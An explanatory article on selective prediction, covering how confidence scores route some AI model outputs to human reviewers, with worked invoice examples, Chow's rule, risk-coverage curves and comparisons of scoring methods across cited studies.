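# Can human reviewers catch model errors when the model chooses what gets reviewed?

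## What does it mean for a model to choose what people review?

Many organisations that use AI models to classify documents, read forms or make routine decisions check only some of the models' answers. The model answers every case, and software estimates how likely each answer is to be right. Answers with low scores go to a person, and the rest are used without anyone reading them. This arrangement is older than modern AI. *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems* (Garris and Wilson, 1992) described a machine at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that read hand-printed forms and passed ambiguous characters to a human typist. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same rule as a common way to deploy a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list.

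Vendors now sell interfaces that make the rule easy to apply. A developer writes a question with a fixed set of options and gets back a probability for each option. OpenAI opened one such product to all developers on 22 October 2026. Its announcement, *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), presents the product as a tool for small decisions made so often that their cost and delay add up.

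### One day's invoices

A hypothetical company receives 10,000 invoices a day and uses a model to read the amount due on each. The model reads $1,240 on one invoice, and the software attaches a *confidence score* of 0.97, an estimate of how likely the output is to be right. The company has set a *threshold* of 0.9, and any output that scores below it goes to a person. This one scores higher, so the company pays the invoice without anyone checking the amount. Outputs that no person checks are called *auto-accepted outputs*. The next invoice is a creased photocopy with a score of 0.62. The system sends it to a person instead of answering, which is called *deferral*. The invoice waits in the *review queue* until a clerk compares the figure with the page and confirms or changes it.

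The company auto-accepts the 8,000 invoices that score above the threshold, out of 10,000. *Coverage*, the share of all outputs that are auto-accepted, is 80%. The model has misread 500 invoices, and 100 of them are among the 8,000, so the *selective risk*, or error rate among auto-accepted outputs, is 1.25%. Each of the 100 is a *confident error*, a wrong output with a score above the threshold. The other 400 are in the review queue, so the *share of errors routed* is 80%. The clerks correct 300 of these 400, a *catch rate* of 75%. They also change 20 correct readings into wrong ones, and each such change is a *wrong override*. The company is left with 220 wrong amounts, or 2.2% of its invoices, made up of 100 confident errors, 100 errors the clerks didn't correct and 20 wrong overrides. Without review, it would have had 500.

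Of the 2,000 invoices in the clerks' queue, 1,600 were already correct. Yao and colleagues give a formula for the share of all cases that are correct but still go to a person: accuracy − coverage × (1 − selective risk). For the invoices, this is 0.95 − 0.80 × 0.9875 = 0.16. For example, they sent the request "hey siri what's the time" to an OpenAI model in several languages, with a threshold of 0.9. The model identified the request correctly in English, Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30, so only the English version skipped human review. Over 1,000 such items, 22% of the English requests and 32% of the Swahili ones went to a person even though the model had identified them correctly.

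Any of these figures may change. A selective risk measured on last year's invoices may not hold once a supplier with a new layout arrives. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases used to test a system and those it handles in use. The catch rate depends on the clerks, who may show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. They may also show a *vigilance decrement*, a fall in detection as a person keeps watching for rare events, or the *low-prevalence effect*, a tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The company will not find the 100 confident errors by studying its queue. To estimate their number, it needs a *random audit*, in which people check a random sample of outputs regardless of their scores.

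### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two largely independent ways. *Calibration* is how closely the scores match the share of outputs that are right, so about 90% of outputs with a well-calibrated score of 0.9 are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right outputs above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly picked right output has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

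The table compares three scores on the same 10,000 invoices, 500 of them misread. The last row shows the company's own score, simplified to two values.

| Scores | Calibration | AUROC | What reaches the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 on every invoice | Perfect: 95% are right | 0.5 | Nothing at a threshold of 0.9; all 10,000 at 0.96 |
| 0.60 on the 9,500 right readings, 0.55 on the 500 wrong ones | Poor: all are right at 0.60, none at 0.55 | 1 | All 10,000 at a threshold of 0.9; exactly the 500 errors at 0.58 |
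| 0.9875 on 8,000 readings (100 wrong), 0.80 on 2,000 (400 wrong) | Perfect | 0.82 | 2,000 invoices at a threshold of 0.9, with 400 of the 500 errors |

For routing, discrimination matters more than calibration. A score that is 0.95 for every invoice is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which ones a clerk should open. The badly calibrated score in the middle row would sort the invoices perfectly, provided someone first used labelled examples to set the threshold at 0.58. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), likewise notes that a score often only needs to rank the cases accurately.

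*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice with a confidence value. Jev's confidence was good enough to support selective review in several settings even though it was not consistently calibrated, while Laya's was less useful for ranking errors. Tests by Yao and colleagues show that checking calibration alone can miss large differences in coverage. On the OpenAI model, the standard measure of miscalibration differed between English and any other language by at most 1.8 percentage points, yet coverage fell from 59% in English to 27% in Javanese.

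### Why not review everything?

A model chooses what people review because reviewing everything would take too much of their time. At a minute each, 10,000 invoices take 167 hours to read, a day's work for about 21 clerks, whereas the queue of 2,000 needs four or five. Garris and Wilson observed that every rejected character adds to the hand-keying that automatic recognition is meant to reduce. In wildlife conservation, motion-triggered cameras take more pictures than rangers and scientists can inspect, and about seven in ten show no animal. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme for deferring some of these pictures to people. It caps the share of images that can go to a person and, within that cap, defers the range of model scores found to give the best overall accuracy.

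They also report that individual volunteers labelled 96.1% of the images correctly and the model 97.2%, while an ideal chooser that always took the better of the two answers would have reached 99.4%. The volunteers and the model mostly made mistakes on different images, so dividing the images well between them could be more accurate than using either alone.

The queue may also help reviewers pay attention. A clerk who opens all 10,000 invoices finds nothing wrong with nineteen out of twenty, and may come to approve the twentieth out of habit. In the queue, one invoice in five is wrong, so the clerk has a better reason to look. This argument is plausible but has less support than the argument from cost. Bondi and colleagues cite research in which people relied too heavily on AI predictions, and other research in which people distrusted an AI after watching it make mistakes. Neither finding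 settles whether a shorter queue with a higher share of errors makes people careful.

### Chow's rule and selective classification

Chow's rule, the classic way to decide how low a score must be to justify review, is to hand over a case when the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of review. It is named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated the reading of worn or smudged print as a problem in statistical decision theory, with a loss for each kind of outcome. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) worked out the general relation between how often such a system errs and how often it declines to answer.

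Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right, *L* the cost of an error and *r* the cost of a review. Accepting the answer costs (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so review is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *L* > *r*, or *p* < 1 − *r*/*L*. If a wrong payment costs $10 to put right and a clerk's review costs $1, the threshold is 0.9. If a wrong payment costs $100, the threshold is 0.99. Later papers usually set the cost of an error to 1 and write *c* for the cost of rejection. In that form, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule as rejecting when the highest class probability is no greater than 1 − *c*. The rule can be applied without knowing the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with *c* = 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability is above 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the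 same decision.

The rule is optimal when *p* is the true probability, but a real system has only an estimate, which may be off. The rule also assumes that each review costs the same, whatever the person does with the case. If the clerks catch only three errors in four, a review saves 0.75 × (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, and the break-even point for the $10 invoice drops from 0.9 to about 0.87, even before counting correct decisions that the clerks wrongly override. The system should therefore send fewer cases when reviewers are fallible. Some later methods, called "learning to defer", take the reviewer's accuracy into account while training the model.

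For decades after Chow, most researchers in the area added reject options to particular learning methods. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the field a new name, selective classification, and set out to find which combinations of coverage and error are achievable. They describe a system as a pair of functions: *f* gives the answer, and *g* equals 1 if the system accepts the case and 0 if it rejects it. Coverage is the average of *g*, and risk is the average loss over accepted cases. An operator can then set a limit on error, say 2%, and look for the largest coverage that stays within it, without assigning a penalty to errors. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model and contrasts it with Chow's cost-based one.

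El-Yaniv and Wiener analyse an idealised, noise-free setting in which one of the candidate rules is perfectly correct. If the number of candidates is finite, a system can guarantee zero errors on a guaranteed share of cases by answering only when all the rules that fit the training data agree. With infinitely many candidates, the system may have to reject every case to be certain of making no errors. This happens even with simple linear classifiers, for some distributions of cases. Researchers have since applied the framework to language models. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses it to judge whether a model produces a useful confidence signal by checking its own answers.

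### Who does the choosing?

In the simplest design, the model that gives the answer also scores it. A classifier's score may be the probability of its top option, as in the tests by Yao and colleagues. A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers, or review its own answer. These methods need no second system, but when an answer is wrong, the model that made the mistake also produces the score.

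A second model can do the scoring instead. Garris and Wilson tried this on hand-printed digits. One version of their system applied a threshold to the classifier's strongest output. In the other, a separate neural network used all the classifier's outputs to accept or reject the reading. They expected the extra network to do better, but it did not. They attributed this to the classifier having already removed nearly everything useful except its strongest output, so an effective second network would need information that had not passed through the first. A scorer that examines the original input has such information. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish cases that are ambiguous between known classes from cases unlike anything in the training data, and most ordinary classifiers' confidence values reflect only the ambiguity. A separate model that looks at the page could notice that an "invoice"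 is really a delivery note.

An agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps with software tools, may decide for itself when to involve a person. An invoice agent might look up the supplier, match the order and prepare the payment, and stop to ask only if the bank details have changed. The clerk then sees a question or permission prompt partway through the work, which may have no numerical score behind it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain why this is harder to test in *READY or Not*, a framework from the data company Scale AI for deciding whether an agent is fit for use. When review comes after the work is done, a tester can replay saved runs under any threshold. When a person steps in partway through, the agent's next actions change, so testing each rule for when to ask requires new runs or a simulation.

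### Two conditions for success

For review after the work is done, Chatrath and colleagues write overall reliability as *R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *a*<sub>h</sub>, where *c* is coverage, *a* is the share of auto-accepted outputs that are right, and *a*<sub>h</sub> is the share of reviewed cases that are right after review. For the invoices, this gives 0.80 × 0.9875 + 0.20 × 0.94 = 0.978, or an error rate of 2.2%, as before.

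Reviewers can catch only the errors that reach them, and a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its errors will. On 750 clinical audits, Chatrath and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 working alone was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To meet the same reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Even a confidence score that sorts cases well leaves some errors unreviewed. With the method in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the fifth of cases with the lowest confidence contained half of all errors, so someone who read only that fifth would not see the other half.

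People must then correct the errors they are shown. Chatrath and colleagues allow a tester either to measure *a*<sub>h</sub> or to assume it, but they warn that it can change with the threshold, because the queue is a selected and perhaps harder set of cases. The final error rate depends heavily on this number. If the clerks approved everything in their queue, all 500 misreadings would go through, and the company would have paid for 2,000 reviews a day without lowering its error rate.

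## How many of a model's errors reach a reviewer?

A model's error survives review if nobody sees it or if a reviewer sees it and leaves it alone. Reviewers can also add errors by changing outputs that were right. The error rate after review includes all three groups.

Let *e* be the model's error rate, *r* the share of errors routed and *c* the catch rate. (Some of these letters had other meanings in the earlier formulas.) Errors that nobody sees make up *e*(1 − *r*) of all outputs, and errors that reviewers see but miss make up another *er*(1 − *c*). Together they come to *e*(1 − *rc*). Let *q* be the share of all outputs that are right but go to review anyway, and *d* the rate at which reviewers replace them with wrong ones. Wrong overrides then add *dq*, so

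final error rate = *e*(1 − *rc*) + *dq*.

For the invoices, *e* is 0.05, *r* is 0.8, *c* is 0.75 and *q* is 0.16. The clerks changed 20 of the 1,600 correct readings in their queue to wrong ones, so *d* is 0.0125. The formula gives 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.002 = 0.022, the same 2.2% as before.

Even with perfect reviewers (*c* = 1 and *d* = 0), the final error rate would be *e*(1 − *r*). For the company this minimum is 1%, and training the clerks better cannot lower it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) calls this rate the generalized risk, meaning the rate of silent failures among all predictions. Selective risk is the number of those same failures divided by the number of auto-accepted outputs.

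Because *r* and *c* are multiplied, a low value of one limits the benefit of raising the other. Raising the clerks' detection rate from 75% to 100% would lower the company's error rate by one percentage point. If only half the errors reached the clerks, the same improvement would lower it by about 0.6 points.

### A fact-checking experiment

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports enough detail to put numbers into most of the formula. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model, and had an AI fact-checker rate each one as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker searched the web, produced up to 50 usable ratings per sentence and returned the most common one. Its confidence score was the share of ratings that matched the one it returned. 475 people recruited online also rated the sentences without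 seeing the AI's work, and the researchers took a majority vote of about five or six ratings per sentence. They treated labels from high-quality human raters as the correct answers.

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and the human majority vote on 80.6%. The researchers then combined the two, using the human vote for the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote 71.3%. The combined system was right on 89.3% of the whole set.

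These percentages imply the error counts to within one or two. The AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 routed sentences, so *r* was about 0.47, and the other 125 were among the 1,638 sentences that the combined system accepted from the AI. Perfect reviewers would have left only those 125, for an accuracy of about 93.5%. The actual voters got about 80 of their 280 sentences wrong, which brings the total to about 205 errors. Review removed about 31 of the 236 errors. At an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, it took roughly 50 human ratings to remove each one.

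The net figure of 31 leaves out changes that cancelled each other. Jain and colleagues do not split the majority votes by whether the AI was right, but they do so for single raters in a later round. Those raters, also working without help, were right on 61.5% of the routed sentences that the AI had got wrong and 71.3% of those it had got right. In the formula, *c* was therefore 0.615 and *d* was 0.287. Applied to the 280 sentences, these rates give about 68 corrections and 49 wrong overrides. The calculation is rough, since the two rates imply an overall accuracy of 67% and the paper also reports 69.3% for the same group. Still, new mistakes seem to have cancelled most of the corrections, partly because the raters never saw the AI's answer, so every mistake they made on a sentence the AI had got right became a wrong override.

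Sending more sentences to people would not have solved the problem. The combined system did better than the AI alone only at thresholds below about 0.74, and sending everything to people would have given 80.6%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule that explains this pattern. It lowers the threshold in Chow's rule by the error rate that remains after review. The voters left 28.7% of their sentences wrong. Even ignoring the time they spent, sending them a sentence that the AI had more than a 71.3% chance of getting right would have made an error more likely.

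Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best thresholds on these same sentences, so 89.3% may be slightly too high. The gain held when more practised raters gave new ratings of the same sentences, which brought the combined system to 90.3%. In another round, showing raters the evidence that the AI had found raised it to 91.3%. Both results are below 93.5%, the most that the threshold allows.

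### Other systems and thresholds

In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, Ali, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted doctors' notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories, such as spinal or hip disorders. Their classifier was right on 71.5% of a test sample of 5,000 notes, so it made about 1,425 errors. The system deferred a note if the confidence score was low, if the symptoms in the text did not support the category, or if the language of the note raised the risk of a mistake. It deferred 27.7% of the notes, which contained about 861 of the errors. The other 564 were in the outputs it accepted.

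The extra checks may have helped. A policy based on confidence alone deferred 25% of the notes and was right on 80.2% of the rest, for an *r* of about 0.48, compared with 0.60 for the full set of checks. Ali and colleagues warn against reading this as a test of each component, because the policies deferred different numbers of notes. The same classifier was also right on 87.9% of the full test set, 16 points more than on the sample, and chance cannot explain a gap that large in a random sample of 5,000.

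*RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) describes a much stricter policy in a system that classifies defects in photographs of steel surfaces. The classifier got 268 of 270 test images right. The system sent every image with a confidence below 0.90 to a person, and these 237 images (88%) included both errors.

Two errors are too few to show that the score works. A random selection of 237 images would have included both errors 77% of the time. The model was right about all 33 auto-accepted images, but this is also weak evidence, because Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on them goes down to 89.4%.

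The queue also contained only two errors among 237 classifications, which makes wrong overrides a serious concern. If inspectors corrected both errors but changed three of the 235 correct classifications to wrong ones, the factory would end up with more errors than it started with. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would have avoided most of this risk. Only 12 correct images scored below 0.60, as did both errors, so the model would have sent 14 images to inspectors and still included both errors. However, the developers fixed the threshold before they saw the test results, so they could not have known this.

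The table compares these systems with the invoices. The last column is *r* divided by the share of outputs reviewed, which gives the ratio of errors in the queue to errors expected in a random queue of the same size.

| System | Model's error rate (*e*) | Share reviewed | Share of errors routed (*r*) | Floor with perfect reviewers | Errors routed, relative to a random queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
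| Invoices (hypothetical) | 5% | 20% | 80% | 1% | 4 times |
| Fact-checking, Jain and colleagues | 12.3% | 14.6% | 47% | 6.5% | 3.2 times |
| Orthopaedic notes, Ali and colleagues | 28.5% | 27.7% | 60% | 11.3% | 2.2 times |
| Steel defects, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya | 0.7% | 87.8% | 100% (2 of 2) | 0% | 1.1 times |

The steel system has the highest *r* and the least selective queue. It routed every error because it routed nearly everything.

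### The risk–coverage curve

Each threshold gives one value for coverage and one for selective risk. Plotting these pairs for every threshold produces the risk–coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces to El-Yaniv's work of 2010. At 100% coverage, selective risk always equals the model's overall error rate. The important feature of the curve is how far selective risk falls as the system accepts fewer outputs.

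If the score were no better than chance, the curve would be flat. If it were perfect, selective risk would stay at zero until coverage reached the model's accuracy, and then rise because the remaining outputs would all be wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) uses this ideal as an upper bound on accuracy and calls the distance from it the selective classification gap. The invoice company could accept 95% of its invoices without an error if its score were perfect, but its actual score gives a risk of 1.25% at 80% coverage.

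In the clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate overall. But when each model kept only the half of its answers that it was most confident in, the error rate was 20.8% for GPT-5.4 and 16.3% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 needed less human review because of this difference.

Some systems cannot reach every point on the curve. The Gemini models in the same study stated 100% confidence on as many as 73% of the cases. A threshold cannot separate cases with identical scores, so an operator who wanted people to check half of the answers would have to pick some of them by another method.

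*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* points out that a stricter confidence threshold can raise selective risk, the average loss on outputs accepted without review, unless one assumes that higher confidence goes with lower loss. If the most confident outputs are wrong more often than the rest, accepting only those outputs raises the error rate among the outputs that skip review.

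Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it (AURC), where lower is better. AURC depends on both the quality of the confidence score and the accuracy of the model. Across 16 systems, Chatrath and colleagues found a correlation of −0.80 between AURC and accuracy, whereas AUROC had almost no relation to accuracy (−0.12). AURC also gives heavy weight to errors among the most confident outputs. If the most confident output is wrong, selective risk starts at 100%, and that one error raises the left side of the curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* therefore proposes plotting generalized risk, which is the share of all outputs that are silent failures.

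### What a fixed budget does

Many organisations set the threshold by the number of reviewers they can pay. Reviewers then read the lowest-scoring outputs until their time runs out. If they can review a share *b* of all outputs and the model's error rate is *e*, the share of errors that reaches them, *r*, cannot exceed *b*/*e*, however good the score is. For example, if a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers can read 5% of its outputs, at least half of the errors never reach a reviewer.

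In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) measured *r* at a 5% budget for three small open language models on two sets of mathematics problems. They compared two scores. The first was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was right. The second came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activity.

Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 49.4% of the problems in MATH, the harder set. A 5% review budget could cover at most 10.1% of those errors, and the probe routed that many. Nearly every answer in the queue was wrong, but about nine in ten errors still went unreviewed. Gemma 3 12B was wrong on only 6.1% of the problems in GSM8K, the easier set. The same budget could cover up to 82% of those errors, and the probe routed 48.7%. Judged by *r* alone, the probe looks far better on Gemma, even though it reached the limit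 only on Llama. Comparing two scores by *r* is fair only if they rank the same outputs for the same budget.

Gulati and Wunder also prove that the error rate among unreviewed outputs is *e*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*). For Llama on MATH this is 46.7%, only slightly below the 49.4% error rate across all its outputs. A second result is that *r*, averaged over every budget from 0% to 100%, equals *e*/2 + (1 − *e*) × AUROC. AUROC therefore weights an 80% budget as heavily as a 5% budget, though few organisations would pay people to read 80% of a model's outputs.

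AUROC can hide a difference that matters in practice. For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K, the model's own "yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.873 and the probe 0.858, a gap that could be due to chance, so AUROC gave no reason to prefer the probe. But at a 5% review budget, the probe sent 40.2% of the errors to reviewers, compared with 30.8% for the "yes" probability.

A bigger budget raises *r*, but each increase usually adds less than the one before. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested language models on numerical questions about company filings. Qwen3-8B was wrong on about 30% of them. When reviewers took the answers that the model rated least likely to be true, a 10% budget covered 22% of the errors, a 20% budget 37% and a 30% budget 50%. Those figures imply that about two-thirds of the answers in the first tenth were wrong, 45% in the second and 39% in the third. A score that ranked every wrong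 answer ahead of every correct one would have sent nearly all the errors to reviewers with the 30% budget. Wang's probe of the model's internal activity covered 58% of the errors with that budget.

### Evaluations that assume a perfect reviewer

A risk–coverage curve describes only the outputs that nobody checks. Using it to measure the whole system assumes that reviewers correct every error they receive and never change a right answer to a wrong one.

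In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) studied software that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Maganti reports that the best method "removes about 80% of segmentation errors" by deferring 25% of the pixels. The 80% is how much lower the error rate is among accepted pixels than among all pixels. Because there are also fewer accepted pixels, this corresponds to an *r* of about 0.85. No one reviewed the deferred pixels, so the errors in them were not corrected. Maganti also notes that deferring scattered pixels may be impractical for human review.

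Assuming that reviewers are perfect also overstates the benefit for the invoices. Deferral removes 80% of the errors from the auto-accepted outputs, but the company's total errors fall by only 56%, from 500 to 220. In the fact-checking experiment, the same assumption would have overstated the accuracy gain more than threefold, at 5.8 points instead of the 1.6 that real voters achieved.

Ali and colleagues attribute their 60% reduction in accepted errors to deferral. They also consider a hypothetical case in which clinicians correct 70% of the errors they receive. That would fix about 603 errors and leave 822, or 16.4% of all notes, compared with a floor of 11.3%. The scenario leaves out wrong overrides. If clinicians also wrongly changed one in ten of the 524 correct notes in their queue, the final error rate would be about 17.5%.

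Measuring people on ordinary cases does not solve the problem either, because the cases in the queue are harder. In the fact-checking study, the majority vote was right on 80.6% of all sentences but only 71.3% of the routed ones. Someone who applied the first figure to the queue would have predicted a combined accuracy of about 90.7%, but it was 89.3%.

READY, the framework from Chatrath and colleagues, represents human review with *a*<sub>h</sub>, the share of reviewed cases that are right after review. No one carried out the reviews in the clinical audits, and the researchers assumed a value of 0.9. That assumption capped every system's overall accuracy at 90%, however many cases it sent for review, because no system was more than 90% accurate on the cases it kept.

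The framework also gives the lowest value of *a*<sub>h</sub> at which a system still meets its target, with a statistical margin for the cases that people do not review. For the 76% target, reviewers had to get 68% of their cases right with Sonnet 5, 81% with GPT-5.4 and 89% with GPT-5.6-Luna. Luna's approval therefore depends almost entirely on whether the assumed 90% reviewer accuracy is correct. GLM-5.2 could not qualify even with perfect reviewers because it sent them only 10.9% of its cases.

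A single number for the human path can mislead because it combines the catch rate with wrong overrides and outputs the model got right. In the invoice queue, *a*<sub>h</sub> is 0.94, but the catch rate is only 75%. A clerk who approved every invoice without looking would score 0.80, because 1,600 of the 2,000 readings were already correct. An evaluator needs to know the model's accuracy on the routed cases to judge whether *a*<sub>h</sub> reflects any useful work by the reviewers.

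## How well do confidence scores pick out the wrong answers?

A classifier computes a probability for each label, which can serve as its confidence score. A language model writes text, so developers must derive a score in some other way, and their choice affects how many errors end up in the review queue.

### Five ways to score an answer

The method that needs the least computation uses *token probabilities*. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the three tokens in "$1,240" had probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the probability of the whole answer would be their product, 0.85. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this is the likelihood of the text, which differs from the probability that the answer is right. A model that has read the invoice correctly may still divide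 its probability between "$1,240" and "1,240 dollars". Questions with fixed options avoid that problem, but *Confidence Comes from Experience* notes that most providers of leading models do not release token probabilities.

A developer can instead ask the model to write down a number, its *stated confidence*. This works for any model and any kind of output, but it works better after the model has tried the problem. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC on mathematics was 0.500 (chance) when it gave the number before solving the problem and 0.791 when it gave it afterwards. The main weakness is that models use only a few high numbers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers per mathematics question from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated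 confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones.

A third score, the one Jain and colleagues used, is *agreement among repeated samples*, the share of answers that match the most common one. Drawing ten samples takes ten times the compute. The score works better for short answers, which are easy to compare, than for programs or long agent tasks. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested Claude models on 48 hard science questions. Opus 4.7 gave the same answer at least eight times in ten on 88% of them, but its majority answer was right on only 58%. Sonnet 4.6 gave less consistent answers and was right on 63%, so its agreement was a better guide to accuracy.

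The last two methods need training data. To build a *probe* like the one Gulati and Wunder tested, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers. For the last token of each answer, the developer saves the activations at one layer, which are the numbers the network computes there as it processes text. The developer then fits a classifier that predicts from these activations whether an answer is right. This requires access to the model's internals. A *separately trained estimator* takes the question, the reasoning and the answer as text and predicts whether the answer is right.

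Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, trained such an estimator for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and compared it with agreement among five sampled answers. The estimator's AUROC within each set of questions averaged 0.728, against 0.698 for agreement, a gap that could be due to chance. The estimator was clearly better on safety tasks, at 0.730 against 0.616. In one of those tasks, the model gave five identical answers to 62% of the questions, so agreement could not separate right from wrong answers among them. Removing the model's reasoning from the estimator's input lowered its AUROC by 0.140.

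They also estimated how much better a score could be, using an idealised scorer that knew whether the model's four other attempts at each question were right. It reached an AUROC of 0.860, but nobody could use it in practice because it needs the correct answers. The trained estimator achieved only 63% of the idealised scorer's improvement over chance, and agreement achieved 55%.

All five methods use only the current case. *Confidence Comes from Experience* adds the model's record on earlier ones. For each new task, the software finds 50 similar past tasks on which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates how often it was right. It then prompts the model with this record to give a revised confidence, and averages that with the original. In 23 of 24 comparisons, the average had an AUROC at least as high as that of ten-sample agreement, although the model generated the answer only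 once. But the method needs graded past outputs, including high-scoring ones, which a review queue does not supply.

### Calibration error and AUROC for ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right, with only three different scores. The last column is explained below.

| Score | Answers | Right | Share right | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
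| 0.90 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts the answers into groups with similar scores and averages the gap between each group's mean score and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If group *b* holds *n*<sub>b</sub> of the *N* answers,

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*N*) × |accuracy<sub>b</sub> − mean score<sub>b</sub>|.

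The scores are too high by an average of 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.23 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.22, or 22 percentage points.

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs.

Pairing each of the seven right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives 21 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence score in 10 pairs, the two tie in 7, and the wrong answer scores higher in 4. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (10 + 3.5)/21 = 0.64.

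The last column replaces every score *s* with 5(2*s* − 1)/6. Each new score equals the share of answers with that score that are right, so ECE falls to zero. AUROC is still 0.64, because an increasing function preserves the order of the scores and any ties, so all 21 comparisons come out as before. A reviewer with time for the five lowest-scoring answers would get the same five, containing two of the three errors. The third error has the same score as four right answers, and no increasing function can give it a different score from theirs.

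The *Brier score* combines both properties. It is the average of (*s* − *z*)², where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the example, rescaling lowers it from 0.247 to 0.197. A standard decomposition expresses the score as miscalibration minus *resolution*, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each score group lies from the overall accuracy. Rescaling leaves resolution at 0.013, so the whole improvement comes from lower miscalibration. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence, agreement and an internal signal, whose ECEs were all between 0.035 and 0.043. Agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence, although the signals did not all cover the same questions.

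### What rescaling is good for

A common way to rescale is *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores for all options by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 decisions with a mean token probability of 0.973 and got 53% of them right. A temperature of 16.5 lowered the mean to 0.531 and the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a change that could be chance. AUROC can change slightly because, with more than two options, the top option's new probability also depends on how the remaining probability was divided among the others.

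Rescaling still matters to anyone who sets a threshold with Chow's rule, which needs a real probability. It matters less to someone who reviews the lowest-scoring fifth. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model to read reports of medical trials and say whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.037 to 0.017. The model was wrong on 7.3% of the questions, but on only 2.6% of the 80% it was most confident about. Because of this ranking, a reviewer who took the other fifth would see about 72% of the errors, a larger share than any of the real systems compared earlier achieved with a similar queue.

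Scores can also be badly wrong for some groups of cases even when the overall ECE is low. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that, after temperature scaling, a version of Laya had an ECE of 0.045 on Portuguese requests but 0.312 on requests about dates and times. Correcting each group separately can improve the ranking as well as the calibration, because it can change the order of cases from different groups. The developer needs labelled examples from every group to do this.

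### How current models score

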